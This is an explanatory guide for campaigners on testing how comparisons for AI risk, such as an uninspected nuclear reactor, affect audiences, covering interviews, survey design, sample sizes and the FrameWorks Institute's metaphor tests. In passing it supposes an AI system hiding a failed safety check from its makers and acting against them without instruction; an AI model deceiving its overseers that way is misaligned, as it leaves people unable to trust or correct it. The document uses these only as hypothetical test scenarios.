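Researchers have tested few comparisons for AI, so campaigners who want to know how one affects their audience have to test it themselves. Interviews should come first because they are cheap and reveal misunderstandings. A survey costs much more, but it measures how much the comparison changes people's views.

### A comparison and its literal twin

Suppose a campaigner wants outside inspectors in AI companies, and plans to compare an uninspected AI system to an uninspected nuclear reactor. The test needs two versions of the message, equal in length and content, with the comparison in only one of them. Both might begin: "Private companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Some of their own researchers fear losing control of it." Only the last sentence differs:

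- Comparison: "It is like switching on a nuclear reactor that no inspector has visited."
- Literal: "A company can switch it on before any outside safety inspector has visited."

Each sentence has 13 words and mentions the missing inspector. If the campaigner tested only the first version, any rise in concern might come from the reactor or from the news that researchers are afraid.

Even so, the reactor comparison also suggests other ideas. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that telling people one thing about an imaginary situation changes what they believe about the rest of it. For example, calling a country a democracy changed where people thought it was. Readers of the reactor version may likewise assume that governments run AI, or that an AI accident would hurt only people nearby.

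Both versions mention private companies because stating a detail largely stops people from guessing about it. This does little to stop them from guessing about unrelated details, though. To detect those guesses, Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo* questions, which ask about things the message should not affect. Here the campaigner could ask whether the harm would be local or worldwide. Someone who only wants to know which text works better can accept unintended beliefs, since real audiences will form them too, but should still want to know whether the comparison leads people to believe something false.

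### Asking people to explain it back

The campaigner then shows the comparison to about ten people from the intended audience, one at a time, and takes it away. Each person explains it as they would to a friend who hadn't seen it, then says what could go wrong, who would have caused it and what should happen next. Someone who answers "terrorists" or "radiation" has misunderstood the comparison. A person may also say that America should build AI first, which is the lesson that advocates of an AI race draw from the Manhattan Project. The campaigner rewrites the text and tests it on new people until most of them can explain roughly what the campaigner meant.

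Asking people whether they find a message convincing is a poor substitute for measuring whether it persuades them. Across 151 pairs of messages, people's ratings identified the more persuasive one only 58 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. The dials that Engagious gave its focus groups can show which sentences annoy people, but not when people misunderstand a sentence they like.

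These interviews work best aloud, because people who type their explanations may have a chatbot write them. In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of answers written with AI help ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

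### Dividing the audience into groups

The survey software randomly assigns each participant to a group, so the groups differ only by chance and by what they read.

| Group | What its members read | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | Where opinion already stands |
| Literal | The literal version | What the facts do without a comparison |
| Comparison | The reactor version | What the reactor adds to the facts |
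| Rival comparison | The same text, ending "It is like giving a new contractor every key and never checking in." | Whether another comparison works better |
| Counter-frame | The reactor version, then an opponent's reply that AI is software and that inspectors would delay new medicines | How much of the effect survives an argument |

With more money, the campaigner could add a sixth group that reads the literal version and then the same reply. The difference between this group and the counter-frame group would show whether the reactor comparison still helps after people read a reply to it.

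If a test finds no effect, the comparison may be useless or the survey may be too weak to detect its effect. Researchers can find out which by adding a group that reads something much stronger, such as the packet of warnings Hou and colleagues used.

### What to ask, and when

The questions should cover understanding as well as concern and policy:

1. Could this AI take harmful steps that nobody had asked it to take?
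2. If it did, who would be responsible: the company, the government, the users, the AI or nobody?
3. How worried are you, from 0 to 10?
4. Do you support or oppose letting outside inspectors test such systems before companies switch them on?
5. Do you support or oppose a national programme to build such systems before other countries do?

The first question tests whether comparing AI to a reactor has made the audience overlook that AI can act. The fifth tests whether the comparison has led them to support an AI race as well as inspectors.

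Before collecting any answers, the campaigner should *preregister* the test, which means filing a dated plan on a public website. The plan should include the main question, the two groups to compare, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone, and the result that would make the campaigner drop the comparison.

The last step is to ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later, without showing them the message again. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, concluded from 20 survey experiments that information has small but lasting effects on political opinions. The effect of a comparison may fade sooner than that of a fact.

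### How many people it takes

Small groups differ by chance even when they read the same thing. If each group has *n* people, the gap between their averages typically wanders by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By convention, researchers count a gap as real only if it is at least 1.96 times that size, which limits false alarms to 5 percent. To clear this bar in 80 percent of tests, the true effect has to be a further 0.84 times that size. Rearranging gives the number of people each group needs:

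*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The meta-analyses of metaphor supply plausible values of *d*.

| Effect of a metaphor, compared with a literal message | *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Best conditions, Sopory and Dillard (r = .42) | 0.93 | about 20 |
| Political metaphors, concepts | 0.22 | about 320 |
| All metaphors, studies from 2001 to 2015 (r = .09) | 0.18 | about 480 |
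| All metaphors, Sopory and Dillard (r = .07) | 0.14 | about 800 |
| Political metaphors, all | 0.11 | about 1,300 |
| Political metaphors, words only | 0.04 | about 9,800 |

A test with a hundred people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 standard deviations or larger. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is a gap of about 20 percentage points, which very few comparisons will produce.

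Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.14 standard deviations, a test with 100 people per group will find a significant difference in the right direction about one time in six. That difference has to be at least 0.28 to be significant, so it will be at least double the true effect. A campaigner who can afford only 200 participants would do better to spend the money on more interviews.

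Choosing between two comparisons takes even more people. If the reactor has an effect of 0.14 and the contractor 0.07, detecting the 0.07 difference takes 3,200 people per group. Most campaigners will only be able to test whether each comparison beats the literal version, and will have to choose among those that do by what people understood.

Five groups of 800 make 4,000 participants. At $2.50 each, the rate the FrameWorks Institute paid in its own pilot survey, they would cost $10,000 before the platform's fee. If a fifth of them are likely to ignore the follow-up, the campaigner would need to start with 1,000 per group to end with 800.

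### How FrameWorks tested its metaphors

In May 2026 the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, published the most fully documented test of metaphors for AI. The test dealt with bias, not catastrophe. Police forces, for example, use AI to decide where to send officers, and a system trained on arrest records will send more of them to neighbourhoods that the police already patrol heavily. The institute wanted people to see such harm as a product of society rather than a glitch.

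| Stage | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, December 2022 and August 2024 | 100 | Talked about AI by video, saw a message, then talked again |
| Pilot survey | 250 | Rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of five definitions |
| Group sessions, August 2023 | 36 | Discussed definitions, values and examples in groups of six |
| Three survey waves, July 2022 to March 2023 | 7,867 | Read one of 32 messages, or none, then answered questions |

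The dates do not quite fit. The group sessions supposedly helped refine the messages for the surveys, but the surveys had ended five months earlier. In any case, the survey answers come from before most people had heard of AI agents.

The researchers first tested seven metaphors in interviews. Three were an amplifier that turns up any bias in the data, steroids that have side effects, and a telescope that can distort what it magnifies. The others were film audiences who guess the villain from his looks, credit scores that can reflect past discrimination by lenders, a rigged game that favours whoever designed it, and a saw set at the wrong angle that cuts further and further off course. For the surveys, they kept only the amplifier and a version of the rigged game, and added others, including a paper shredder, data mining and an echo.

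FrameWorks recommended the echo and the amplifier, partly because both are everyday words. An echo also needs an original sound, which leads people to look for the source of the bias in society. They may blame individual programmers, so FrameWorks advises also mentioning who holds power. Reading about an echo of powerful interests raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent, compared with reading no message. If the average score without a message were 60 out of 100, that would raise it to about 64. The echo without the mention of power raised agreement by 1.75 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

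The amplifier comparison led to 4 percent less agreement that AI is unbiased. In the interviews, people could explain that AI boosts the bias in its data as an amplifier boosts sound. They also suggested remedies, such as regulation and better training for programmers.

### Where a test can mislead

The largest gap in this research is that FrameWorks Institute compared each message with no message, rather than with a literal version. The successful echo text also defined AI, told readers that it is not conscious and described an unequal society, and any of these could have produced the change. The contrast between the two echo versions suggests that the passage about power produced much of it. The groups were also too small, because with about 225 people in each, the study could reliably detect an effect of 0.26, and the average metaphor has a smaller effect.

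People can agree with a statement without understanding it. In the pilot, some people read that AI is a process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and then rated the statement that AI is designed to search for patterns in data. Agreeing may show only that they remembered the sentence. A better test would describe a new situation, such as an AI system hiding a failed safety check from its makers, and ask participants whether that could happen without anybody telling the system to do it.

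Whether an answer counts as understanding also depends on the tester's goal. The FrameWorks Institute treats the fear that AI could take over as a misconception, and found that telling people AI has no consciousness reduced that fear. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, its August 2026 toolkit, advises against describing AI as having "its own intentions, motivations, or agency". Someone warning about misalignment would count the reduced fear as a failure, because a system can act against its makers without being conscious. Campaigners should therefore check which answers a tester scored as correct before borrowing a metaphor that tested well.

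If a comparison has no effect, a test that asks 20 unrelated questions still has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold. FrameWorks compared 32 messages with no message on five sets of questions. That makes 160 tests, of which about eight would be significant by chance even if no message had any effect. Its surveys also asked about policies, such as letting people sue AI companies, but the graphs it published show only changes in understanding. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015), in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, compared questionnaires with the published papers and found that about 80 percent of papers left out some of the groups or questions. Preregistration lets readers see what was left out.

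Surveying an audience will not reveal that a message is false. In one FrameWorks example, health software labels Black patients high-risk because less money has been spent on their care, and then denies them extra help. In the real case, reported in *Science* in 2019, the software instead rated those patients as lower-risk than they were, so they missed out on help meant for high-risk patients.

Some answers from paid online samples may be written by AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions and found that ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent. The problem looks worse on other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that between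 6 and 41 percent of participants, depending on the platform, failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1 percent of answers from 12 companies and 16 percent from Mechanical Turk, though Prolific paid for the study.

Careless or dishonest people are probably still a bigger problem than bots, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. One way to catch them is to ask whether they have eaten at a restaurant that does not exist. If a tenth of participants ignore the message, its measured effect shrinks by a tenth, and the number of people needed per group rises from 800 to nearly 1,000. It seems less serious that participants may guess what the researcher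 wants and oblige, though this is a more familiar worry. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some of more than 12,000 participants the purpose of the study, and the results did not change.

Surveys also guarantee attention that real audiences rarely give. FrameWorks kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Information changed opinions in the surveys, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had come across them.

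A campaign with a large mailing list can test a comparison by sending each version of its message to a random half of the list and counting how many people sign a petition. This measures behavior, which metaphors have not reliably changed in experiments. Detecting a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent in the share who sign requires about 20,000 recipients for each version.
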